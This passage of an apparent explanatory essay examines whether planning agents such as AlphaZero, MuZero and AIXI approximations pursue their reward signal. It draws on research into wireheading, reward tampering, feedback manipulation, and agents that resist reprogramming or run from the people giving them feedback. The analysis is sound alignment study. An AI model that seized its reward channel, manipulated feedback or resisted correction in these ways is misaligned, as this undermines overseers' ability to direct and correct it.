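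Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the priors not only save time but also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. This is a serious problem for the cache argument as applied to MuZero. If the network were only a shortcut, removing it should slow the search without changing its eventual result. In these experiments, removing it led the search into parts of the model that were inaccurate. They studied only MuZero on three fairly simple tasks, and warn that models trained in other ways, for example to predict the next image, may generalise better.

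### How much of the strength comes from search

Turner's condition is about where most of the optimisation comes from, so the dispute depends partly on measurements. In the best-known comparison, from 2017, Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move without lookahead, had a rating of about 3,055.

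These numbers show that Gwern is right that search makes an enormous difference, and that Turner is right that the network was extremely good without it. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network's rating of 3,055 is only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion. The network would be expected to win about 37% of its games against that program.

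We can't determine from the ratings which part supplies "most" of the strength. The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so the 59% we get by dividing 3,055 by 5,185 is meaningless.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a scale with a meaningful zero. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. An untrained policy scored 0% and full MuZero 100%. They then removed the tree search from different stages:

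| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and in the final test | 100% |

A trained MuZero keeps about 90% of its strength when its search is switched off, but one that never had search reaches less than half of full strength. Search therefore contributes about 10 percentage points if only its use after training counts, or about 53 if its use during training counts too. Gwern includes search during training because he sees the network as a cache of that search's results. Turner asks what drives the trained system's decisions, so the 10-point figure is more relevant to his question.

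The median also hides large differences between tasks. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search in the final test. On the tasks other than Go, Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations per move from 10, 25 or 50, depending on the task, to 625. The median score fell by 4.7 percentage points, perhaps because errors in the learned model accumulated. With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, the extra search typically raised scores by only about 2 points.

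One of Hamrick and colleagues' experiments illustrates Byrnes's point. They replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without using the policy network, and had the agent take the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part in use. They suggest that the value function makes its largest errors on actions the agent rarely takes. A planner that considers all actions equally and picks the highest value will tend to choose rarely taken actions whose value is overestimated. The agent maximised the learned value function and collected much less reward as a result.

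None of these measurements exactly matches Turner's condition, though, because he asks about search on an explicit reward, and most of the search in AlphaGo Zero compares values from the network. Even if search supplied nearly all of a program's strength, the program could still be choosing actions using learned estimates. The figures also come from games and simple control tasks between 2017 and 2023, and a newer planner could rely on search to a different degree.

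### The programs that beat KataGo

KataGo is a superhuman Go program of the AlphaZero type. In 2022, researchers trained opponents specifically to beat it. The opponents play poor Go by normal standards but win by steering KataGo into unusual positions that it misjudges.

A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* cited this result against Gwern's claim that training will favour agents that plan. The commenter thought training would favour them only if their value estimates were very accurate, nothing in the environment exploited their errors, and no simpler policy did better with the same compute. Go should be close to the best case for a planner because it has two players, exact rules and no hidden information. If value estimates aren't accurate enough even in Go, the commenter did not expect them to be accurate enough in messier environments.

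Gwern did not see why the attacks were relevant, because programs that don't plan tend to be even easier to fool. Gwern said this was much of the reason for moving from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, since policy gradient methods could not remove AlphaGo's "delusions", positions that it badly misjudged. Gwern added that overestimates can be useful because they lead an agent to explore, and that accuracy hardly matters in many situations, such as when an animal in a T-shaped maze can only go left or right.

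That is a reasonable answer to whether planners do better than agents that don't plan, but it doesn't show that search removes the network's errors in practice. KataGo has the exact rules of Go, so an unlimited search would refute every trick. It loses to them because the searches it can run are too short.

The attacks don't show, however, that KataGo has a goal other than winning. A chess player who falls into a trap is still trying to win. Gwern made a similar complaint to Turner in 2024, finding it baffling that a program would fail to count as optimising for reward merely because its network is not omniscient. The attacks reveal a false estimate, which a program could make whether it aims to win or aims for something closely correlated with winning.

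### Which part of the dispute is about words

Turner himself suggested that he and Gwern might be using the phrase "optimization target" differently. For the tree with two moves, they would agree on which move the program plays in every row. They would also agree that AIXI optimises reward, and that a search would too if it scored every leaf with the true reward.

Gwern and Turner disagree about what to call the goal of a program that chooses moves using an imperfect estimate of reward. Gwern uses the word for the quantity that the estimate came from and that more search would approach, while Turner uses it for whatever guides the program's decisions now. No experiment can settle this, because both descriptions fit the same moves. Gwern's usage is convenient for predicting how a board-game program will change as computers get faster, and Turner's for predicting what a given program will do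 with the search it has.

Other parts of the disagreement are factual: whether learned values come close to true reward outside games, which Byrnes doubts, and whether future AI systems will rely mainly on direct search. The commenter who proposed the middle position expects they will and thinks most of the danger comes from such systems. Turner replied that direct optimisation had not worked at scale and asked why that would change.

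Researchers can also test a particular program fairly directly by changing the rules in its simulator without retraining its network. Suppose AlphaZero's simulator were changed to count stalemate, normally a draw in chess, as a win for the player who forces it. In endgames where the search reaches stalemate, AlphaZero would start to play for it at once. In the opening, where the search almost never reaches the end of the game, it would play much as before until it was retrained. A planner that searched every game to the end would change its openings immediately as well.

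## Whether AIXI's behaviour carries over to computable approximations

AlphaZero and MuZero use trained networks to evaluate most of the future, so Turner does not count them as optimising reward. Other researchers have built programs on AIXI's rule of choosing the action with the highest expected total reward. These programs are designed to aim for reward, so they show what else a planner needs to behave like AIXI.

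### MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXI weighs every program that fits its past and considers every possible future up to its last step. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both calculations with approximations a computer can run, producing an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

MC-AIXI-CTW plans with ρUCT, a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm. The tree alternates between the agent's choice of action and the model's sampling of an observation and reward, like the maxima and sums in AIXI's formula. At a leaf, ρUCT plays random actions inside the model until it reaches a fixed horizon, then adds up the predicted rewards on the path. It has no value network, so every number in the tree is a total of predicted rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore meets Turner's condition that most of a system's optimisation comes from explicit search on reward.

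The model also updates its predictions within each simulated future, so the search, like AIXI's, can select an action purely for the information it provides. With unlimited simulations, the search's value estimates converge to the exact values under the model.

For learning, MC-AIXI-CTW uses context-tree weighting, which predicts observations and rewards one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which are sets of rules for guessing the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use one probability for reward after a button press and another after ordinary work, or the same probability for both. If a rule has applied to b ones and a zeros so far, its probability for another one is

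(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The agent averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth. Simpler trees start with more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less and over 200 billion of depth six or less, but context-tree weighting computes the average in a number of steps proportional to the depth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rubbish robot can only work or press its button, and each step brings a reward of 0 or 1. It has worked for 100 steps, received a reward of 1 on 10 of them, and never pressed the button. With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees, with equal starting weights. In the tree that doesn't distinguish the actions, a press has a 10.5/101 chance of reward, or about 10%. In the tree that does, the chance is 50%, because there is no data on pressing. Both trees have fitted the past equally well, so the robot's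 overall estimate is their average, about 30%. The estimate for working is about 10%, so the robot presses the button. If the press brings a reward of 1, the estimate for the next press rises to 64%.

The robot tries the button because the estimator treats an unknown outcome as a coin toss, not because the robot has worked out how the button is wired. If work had brought a reward on 60 of the 100 steps, the estimated chance of a reward from the button would be about 55%, and a robot that looked only one step ahead would keep working.

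The maximum depth also limits which hypotheses the agent can consider. If each step takes up 8 bits and the trees have a depth of 96, the agent can use only the last 12 steps. If it jams the button down and the rewards start 20 steps later, with no visible sign in between, no tree can connect the rewards to the jammed button.

Veness and colleagues report encouraging results on various tasks that involved chance and hidden information, but their approach learns slowly. Aslanides (2016) did not use context-tree weighting for a set of browser demonstrations in *AIXIJS* because it would have taken too long to learn even small mazes.

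### The AIXIjs wireheading demonstration

AIXIjs is a JavaScript program that runs AIXI-like agents in small grids of tiles. John Aslanides wrote it for a master's thesis that Leike and Hutter supervised. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it observes only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. The maze contains a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile until the agent steps on it and receives a reward. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a related paper by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, the reward is −1 for an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 from the dispenser about three-quarters of the time.

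For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, the program replaces every later reward with about 9 × 10^15, the limit up to which JavaScript represents every integer exactly. The agent, AIξ, follows AIXI's rule but considers a limited set of environments instead of all computable ones. It looked six steps ahead.

At first, the agent explored normally, looking for the dispenser. When it came within six steps of the blue tile, it stopped searching and went straight there. After that it had no incentive to do anything useful, since every action brought the maximum reward.

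Aslanides does not specify the model the agent uses in this demonstration. In the model most of his experiments use, the agent knows the layout of the maze and how the tiles work before its first move, and is unsure only where the dispenser is. The agent in the demonstration headed for the blue tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have predicted a huge reward there, most likely because Aslanides had built the tile's effect into the model. The demonstration illustrates, as he intended, that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser, but it is not evidence that an agent would discover by itself that it could tamper with its reward.

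The size of the reward also made the choice easy. When the dispenser gives a reward of about 75 per step, the blue tile is worth trying even if the agent thinks it has only a one-in-100-trillion chance of working. But the tile had no effect on the agent's behaviour from seven steps away.

Aslanides's other experiments show why the agents plan only a few steps ahead. The maze has 5 actions and 48 combinations of observation and reward, so six steps allow 240^6 sequences, or about 190 trillion. The standard planner in AIXIjs is ρUCT, usually with 600 simulations per move. It doesn't account for the fact that moving left and then right returns the agent to the same tile, so it wastes many simulations on back-and-forth moves. Even an agent given the true environment as its model scored below the optimum, and with very few simulations it never found the dispenser.

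In another experiment, this fully informed agent could take a reward of 4 at every step or collect 1,000 every sixth step, an average of about 167 per step. It found the better policy only if it looked at least six steps ahead, and even then it could miss the large reward if the search explored too little. An agent that pursues reward with a perfect model can therefore still collect only about 2% of what it could get.

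In one maze, the two agents that earned the most reward gave it no weight and sought unpredictable observations instead. The dispenser was the only tile with a random output, so these agents found it and stayed there. Aslanides could not explain why AIξ earned so much less, and considered a bug possible but unlikely.

### How a prior can keep AIXI from exploring

A prior is the set of weights an agent gives its hypotheses before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad prior can make even AIXI perform badly for ever. Aslanides reproduced one case, called a dogmatic prior. His agent started in a corner of a maze, believing that the neighbouring tiles were very probably traps. In a trap it would lose 5 points per step for ever, while waiting in the corner it lost only 1. The maze had no traps, but the agent never learned this because it stayed in the corner for the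 whole simulation.

A dogmatic prior has to be far stronger to keep an agent away from an enormous reward than from a modest one. Suppose the agent believes it would earn 75 per step outside if there were no trap, and ignore the time it would take to get there. If the probability of a trap is q, leaving is worth −5q + 75(1 − q) per step and staying is worth −1, so the agent stays if q is above 95%. If the reward were the blue tile's 9 × 10^15 instead of 75, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the way was clear would be enough to make the agent leave.

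More experience doesn't necessarily correct the prior. Veness and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true environment with a starting weight w, its total squared prediction error over its whole life is at most ln(1/w) on average, or about 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. But this bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, so the agent may never correct a false belief about an action it always avoids.

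AIXI's own weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the universal computer U in its formula. If "any new move leads to a trap" is a very short program on U, AIXI can start out dogmatic. It could likewise start out convinced that touching its reward button would end all reward, and so leave the button alone. It would still be aiming for reward, and good evidence that the button was safe to press could change its behaviour at once.

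### Self-AIXI

AIXI searches through possible futures from scratch at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, which replaces this search with learned predictions of its own actions. Like AIXI, it has a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment, but it also has one about its own policy. To value an action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest value and adds this choice to its record of its own behaviour, so it gradually learns to predict a better policy.

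The earlier example of the robot and the button shows how this differs from planning. With a discount factor of 0.9, working was worth about 1.26, and driving to the desk and holding the button down was worth 9. AIXI would assume that it would hold the button once it got there. Suppose Self-AIXI instead predicts that it would hold the button with probability p and otherwise drive back and work, which would be worth about 1.02 after the detour. Going to the desk is then worth

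9p + 1.02(1 − p)

This exceeds 1.26 only if p is above about 3%. If Self-AIXI assigns a lower probability to holding the button, it stays at work and never observes what it would do at the desk.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI nevertheless converges to AIXI. More exactly, in every environment μ in its class, the expected difference between the optimal value and Self-AIXI's value shrinks to zero over time. Both values refer to the environment mixture, and the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI itself generates in μ. The theorem has two main conditions:

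- The agent's class of policies must include Self-AIXI itself.
- Self-AIXI must be "sensible off-policy". After the worst single action it could take, its average shortfall from the optimum must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after its own choice, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the second condition allows the shortfall to be only about 1% larger. Self-AIXI must therefore act almost as well after actions it would never choose as after those it does. The condition is meant to exclude agents like the robot that would not know what to do at the desk. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but do not prove it.

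A further theorem shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward in the true environment also approaches AIXI's. It has the additional condition that, on the histories Self-AIXI generates, the environment mixture comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over.

Catt and colleagues' last theorem is about classes of environments for which some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment in the class. Self-AIXI will also learn to do so if its class of policies includes the successful ones and the behaviour it predicts for itself becomes almost as valuable as theirs. The team had not yet found interesting classes that meet all these assumptions.

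An approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. Both approximations used context-tree weighting.

### AIQI

Self-AIXI doesn't search ahead, but it still has a model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, which doesn't explicitly learn such a model. It uses a weighted mixture of return predictors to predict the return directly from its history and a possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

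AIQI predicts the return over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It can't check a prediction until those H steps are over, so it compares predictions with actual returns every N steps, where N is at least H. N staggered sequences of these comparisons cover every step.

Kim and Lee's main theorem uses rewards and returns on a scale from 0 to 1. For any tolerance ε, they show how to set the parameters τ, H, M and N so that, in every environment in a given class, AIQI's expected return will with probability 1 eventually stay within ε of the best available from its current situation. The theorem assumes geometric discounting, but they extend it to some other kinds.

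It also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the correct one for its own behaviour in each environment in the class. This is circular, because AIQI's behaviour depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. Meulemans and colleagues use the same construction for agents that predict their own actions.

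For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the conditions in the theorem give the following settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, τ | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Length of the predicted return, H | 917 steps |
| Levels of return, M | At least 10,000 |
| Interval between recorded returns, N | At least 1,307 steps |

AIQI thus takes hundreds of future steps into account without simulating any of them. But the theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes. Suppose AIQI has five actions, and tampering with its reward requires six particular actions in a row, none of which it currently favours. At this rate of random action, it would find the sequence about once in 10^28 attempts. It could find it sooner if the early steps looked promising, or if its predictors generalised from similar situations.

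Kim and Lee also prove that, with the same settings, AIQI comes within ε of the optimum in the mixture of environments, which is the standard that defines AIXI. But AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, even where AIXI would learn to act optimally. They prove this for some specially constructed environments, with predictors that include all computable variable-order Markov models, a horizon of at least two steps, a small enough tolerance and enough levels of return. AIQI can fail because it learns how well each action turned out for the other agent, given what that agent did next. For example, if a recorded robot always went to the desk and then left without pressing the button, AIQI would learn that going to the desk is a waste of time, whereas AIXI could work out what would happen if it stayed and pressed the button.

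Kim and Lee also repair the proof for Self-AIXI. They consider its assumptions unjustified, citing an earlier criticism by Cole Wyeth. If Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random, they can prove that it comes close to the optimum without assuming the "sensible off-policy" condition. The robot that avoids the desk would occasionally end up there by chance and find out what it does next.

In one respect, the guarantee for AIQI is stronger than any for AIXI. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard for tolerances below a quarter. If tampering brings the most reward, AIQI must eventually do almost as well as an agent that tampers, provided the option remains open, whereas AIXI may never try tampering. However, Catt and colleagues note that agents meeting the strictest standards of this kind are certain to die eventually.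 AIQI's standard is slightly weaker, but an agent that never stops exploring at random will eventually take any single fatal action that stays available to it. After that, it can be optimal only in the sense that it has no better option.

AIQI shows, at least in theory, that an agent can have AIXI's aims without being a planner. It chooses actions for their predicted reward and eventually earns nearly as much as possible, with no search or explicit model of the environment. Calling it "model-free" could mislead, because a program that predicts returns well might do so by simulating the environment internally.

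But AIQI, like AIXI, pursues reward because its designers wrote that aim into its decision rule, so it doesn't count against Turner's view of what real training produces. AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all compare actions by predicted reward, and comparing actions this way is a better sign that an agent pursues reward than planning is.

### What an approximation can lack

An approximation of AIXI pursues its reward signal as AIXI does only if it keeps AIXI's decision rule, includes a hypothesis in which it can seize the reward channel, gives that hypothesis enough probability, and plans far enough ahead to benefit from seizing the channel.

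AlphaZero lacks the hypothesis because its model contains only the rules of a board game. An AIXIjs agent also lacks it if the agent's hypotheses differ only in where the dispenser is. If someone added a blue tile without changing that agent's model, the agent would predict an ordinary tile there. MC-AIXI-CTW can represent many forms of tampering, but not those whose effects are delayed for longer than its memory covers.

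If an agent has the hypothesis, the probability it needs depends on its horizon. Take the rewards from the earlier button calculation (0.5 per step for honest work, 1 for control) and a harmless failure, but suppose the agent looks m steps ahead without discounting and the attempt takes k steps without reward. The attempt then pays if its chance of success is greater than

k / (m − k)

| Horizon m | Attempt takes 2 steps | Attempt takes 10 steps | Attempt takes 100 steps |
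|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 50% | never worth trying | never worth trying |
| 100 steps | 2% | 11% | never worth trying |
| 1,000 steps | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

Pressing an unguarded button might take two steps, but evading people who want to stop the agent could take thousands. Search alone is unlikely to look that far ahead, because the number of simulations needed for accurate planning grows exponentially with the horizon, as Aslanides notes. AIQI avoids this problem by learning long-term returns from experience, but it can't predict the reward from tampering until it has experienced tampering or something its predictors treat as similar. An agent would be more dangerous if it combined a long horizon with a model good enough to predict the results of tampering it has never tried.

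Better approximations will tend to have longer horizons and more accurate models, because both also help agents do their intended tasks. The remaining factor is the hypothesis, which designers can withhold from a chess-playing agent. Cohen argued that it is harder to withhold from an agent that works in the wider world.

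## Planning for a reward signal and planning with a reward function

Designers can also change what a planner adds up, instead of keeping tampering out of its model. One planner predicts the rewards it will receive and maximises their total. Another predicts what will happen in the world and scores it with its current reward function. People describe both as maximising reward, but only the first gains by seizing its reward button.

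### Two robots with the same model

Suppose two copies of the rubbish robot have the same accurate model of the room, including the desk and the button, and both use a discount factor of 0.9. The signal planner adds up the numbers it expects to arrive on the wire. As before, binning a can every six steps is worth about 1.3 and holding down the button is worth 9, so the signal planner holds down the button.

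The function planner has its own copy of the rule "1 for each piece of rubbish that lands in the bin" and applies it to the events its model predicts. Binning cans still scores 1.3, but holding down the button scores 0 because no rubbish lands in the bin. The function planner predicts the 1s on the wire as accurately as the signal planner does, but they don't count towards its score. In Turner's corridor, the signal planner goes left to the unattended button and the function planner goes right to the cans.

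Gwern and Turner mostly don't address this difference in their dispute. Both robots meet Turner's condition, because each chooses its actions by explicit search on a reward criterion. Gwern's point about longer searches doesn't distinguish between them either. Cohen's argument does depend on the difference, because his agent has to infer what it is supposed to aim for from the rewards it receives, while the function planner already has the rule.

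### AlphaZero, MuZero and a reachable button

When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it plans with a reward function, because it uses the rules of chess to score the simulated final position. Suppose its model also covered the computer memory that stores its game results. A plan to get checkmated and then overwrite the stored loss with a win would still score −1, because the simulated game would still end in checkmate.

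AlphaZero's learned values are a less clear case. Its network learned them from recorded results, so AlphaZero would now aim for the wrong positions if someone had falsified the records during training, although no chess move can falsify a record.

MuZero is a signal planner because it learned its predictions from the rewards and results it received. Everitt and colleagues consider it safe for a planner to learn how its actions change the world, but they warn about planners that, like MuZero, also learn to predict reward from the observed signal. Once such an agent has encountered a few tampered rewards, a good model will start to predict high reward for some forms of tampering. Until then, the planner can look like one that uses the current reward function.

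Games normally keep the reward channel out of the player's reach. Everitt and colleagues mention an exception, a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An intelligent agent might be able to use the bug to set its own score.

If MuZero controlled the rubbish robot with its usual discount factor of 0.997, binning a can every six steps would give a discounted return of about 55, and holding down the button would give about 332. If it pressed the button a few times while exploring, its model would learn to predict the resulting 1s, and its search would favour the button. The function planner would learn what appears on the wire from the same experience, but it wouldn't change its choice.

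The designers couldn't turn MuZero into a function planner just by giving it the rule about rubbish, because its hidden state may contain nothing the rule could apply to. A function planner must be able to look up the reward for any imagined state without visiting it, an ability Everitt and colleagues call query access. The reward function therefore has to accept the agent's own representation of the world as input.

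### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by tampering. A circle stands for an event or quantity, a square for one of the agent's decisions, and a diamond for something the agent tries to maximise. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can affect only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains by doing so only if a diamond lies further downstream. It has an incentive to tamper with a quantity if arrows lead from one of its decisions to that quantity, and then on to a diamond without passing through another of its decisions. If every path from the quantity to a diamond passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain only better information by influencing the quantity.

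Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so the settings start at D = 1 and K = −1. But the agent can flip each setting between 1 and −1 by stepping on that setting's tile on the grid. With three rocks and one diamond, an agent that leaves the settings alone earns at most 1 per step. An agent that flips K to 1 can push all four objects into the goal area and earn 4 per step, although the result is worth 1 − 3 = −2 under the original settings.

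In the diagram, an arrow runs from the agent's action to the reward function's settings, and another from those settings to the reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may therefore have an incentive to tamper with its reward function, unless that function already gives the maximum reward everywhere.

Everitt and colleagues assume in their diagrams that the agent maximises its objective and understands the general structure of its environment. They note that a real system's behaviour will also depend on its training algorithm, its data and chance. Designers can use the analysis to see what a given objective would encourage, but not to predict the objective that training will produce, which is Turner's question.

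### Scoring the future with today's function

An ordinary planner at step t chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Here S is the state of the world at each step, Θ is the reward function in force at that step, and m is the last step. Current-reward-function optimisation changes this to

R(Sₜ; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ)

The planner now scores every future state with the reward function it has at step t. Flipping K and pushing everything into the goal area scores −2 per step instead of 4, so the agent no longer gains by doing this. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

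A new reward function would still change what the agent does later, and designers have to decide whether the planner should take this into account. Everitt and colleagues call a planner that does so TI-aware (TI is short for "time-inconsistency"). Suppose the person intends to reprogram the rubbish robot tomorrow to collect bottles instead of cans. A TI-aware planner predicts that fewer cans will reach the bin, so it has a reason to stop the person. For the same reason, it will protect its reward function from accidents and intruders.

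A TI-unaware planner chooses each action as if it would go on collecting cans even if its reward function changed, so it lets the person reprogram it. But if the shortest path to a can crossed the keyboard, it would take that path and might scramble its reward function.

Accepting correction does little good if the correction comes too late. Everitt and colleagues imagine a TI-unaware agent that can start a diamond-making process nobody will be able to stop. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function once those are made. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards every diamond.

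Designers may also get a TI-aware or TI-unaware agent without choosing to. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, and may be naturally TI-unaware. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and may be naturally TI-aware.

### The expert and the fool

Designers who can't write down the right reward function can let the agent infer it from people's feedback and update its estimate as more comes in. The agent might then tamper with the feedback. Everitt and colleagues work through an example with three time steps and two actions.

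The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and in this case wants diamonds. At the first step, an honest expert has just told the agent so. The agent can then fetch a rock, which always succeeds, or look for a diamond, which succeeds one time in four. It can also ask the expert again, or ask a fool who always answers "rock". It gets a reward of 1 whenever what it has just collected matches the latest feedback.

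Looking for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then fetching a rock has an expected reward of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore asks the fool, and the user gets an unwanted rock. With ten actions instead of two, asking the fool would have an even larger advantage, with an expected reward of 9 compared with 2.5 for looking for diamonds.

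Three other designs evaluate the same plans differently:

| Agent | How it scores what it collects | Diamonds twice | Fool, then rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | By the latest feedback at the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| TI-unaware | By the feedback it has now | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | By the feedback it would have received if it had followed a safe policy | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uninfluenceable | By what the user really wants, with feedback only as evidence | 0.5 | 0 |

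The last three agents all look for diamonds, but each depends on something the designers must supply. The TI-unaware agent needs to have met the expert first. If it had met the fool first, it would fetch rocks and have no reason to consult the expert, so Everitt and colleagues say correct feedback must be much more likely than incorrect feedback. The counterfactual agent needs a safe policy that never visits the fool, and a model accurate enough for the agent to infer what feedback that policy would have produced.

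The uninfluenceable agent needs a correct account of how feedback depends on what the user wants, including after the agent has manipulated someone. It can't learn this account from data because it never observes what the user wants. If the account is correct, the agent treats the fool's answer as uninformative, so it gains nothing by asking the fool.

A TI-aware agent is a poor choice when people are supposed to keep giving feedback. In a version where the expert and the fool chase the agent, it runs away from both to keep its current reward function.

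### From forged inputs to model-based utility functions

A planner with a secure reward function can still fake the function's input. If the rubbish robot applies its rule to predicted camera images, taping a photograph of falling cans over the lens scores as high as putting cans in the bin. Everitt and colleagues also give a version that applies the function to the agent's beliefs about the world. With this version, a robot that tapes up a photograph still believes the bin is empty, so it gains nothing. The robot also forms its predicted beliefs with its current model, which removes the incentive to corrupt its future beliefs. The designers still have to give the robot accurate beliefs and identify which parts of them represent cans.

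Bill Hibbard proposed agents of this kind in 2012, with what he called "model-based utility functions". Such a function assigns a number to each state of the world, as the agent's model represents it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept his argument that such an agent does not wirehead, since the reward signal plays no part in what it maximises. They compare the question to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. Hibbard's agent, unlike a reinforcement learner, would not enter the machine.

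The drawback is that somebody has to write the utility function. This is hard for a goal like making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world inside a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

### Learning a utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could direct with rewards but that had no reason to wirehead. In their proposal, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about which utility function is correct.

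That isn't enough by itself. Suppose the robot takes a single action and thinks it equally likely that people want cans in the bin or on the shelf, with a can in the right place worth 1. If it bins a can and leaves the button alone, it has a 50% chance of having done the right thing, so the action is worth 0.5. If it bins the can and jams the button down, it is certain to receive a reward of 1. It will take this as proof that people want cans in the bin, so it values the action at 1. Everitt and Hutter show that, without further restrictions, their agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

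They therefore let the agent take an action only if, for every state it might lead to, the probability of receiving each reward equals the probability that the right utility function assigns that number to the state. When the robot bins a can without jamming the button, both probabilities are 50% for a reward of 1. When it also jams the button, it is certain to receive a 1, but the probability that the right utility function assigns 1 to the state is still only 50%, so it may not jam the button.

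Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every permitted action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, C(u) is the agent's present confidence in utility function u, and the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The reward signal no longer appears in the formula, but the agent can still learn from the rewards it actually gets. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk should.

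The proof covers only one action and one reward. The argument that the agent learns the right utility function also assumes that the signal is accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it, which is a strong assumption for a robot with a human supervisor. If the person misses one can in twenty, the probability of receiving a 1 for honest binning is 47.5%, while the probability that the state deserves a 1 is still 50%. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid honest work too. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how designers can reliably choose starting beliefs about utility functions that agree with the agent's predictions of reward.

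### AIXI without a reward signal

AIXI's goal can be defined without rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace its sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history of actions and observations, and show that an optimal policy exists. They are partly responding to Cohen's argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it, and suggest that a goal users can specify may be better for alignment.

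Continuity roughly means that a long enough stretch of history nearly fixes the utility, whatever happens afterwards. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a single reward worth 1 − 1/t at step t, it should claim the reward eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

Wyeth and Hutter also need to assign a value to histories that end early, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. In one example, a safe action brings a reward of 1, while a risky action brings 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If the history's end is treated as death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1.

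They propose treating the end as ignorance instead and assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent takes the gamble. Whether the agent takes the gamble can therefore depend on how its designers interpret a gap in its predictions.

Wyeth and Hutter's version removes the reward signal, but that alone doesn't stop the agent from forging its inputs. The utility function applies to the agent's history of actions and observations, not to the state of the world. A robot whose utility depends on seeing cans in the bin could still tape up a photograph of them, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box. A utility function could penalise taping up the photograph, since the history includes that action, but someone would have to specify which actions make an observation untrustworthy.

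### Agents that can move their own feedback

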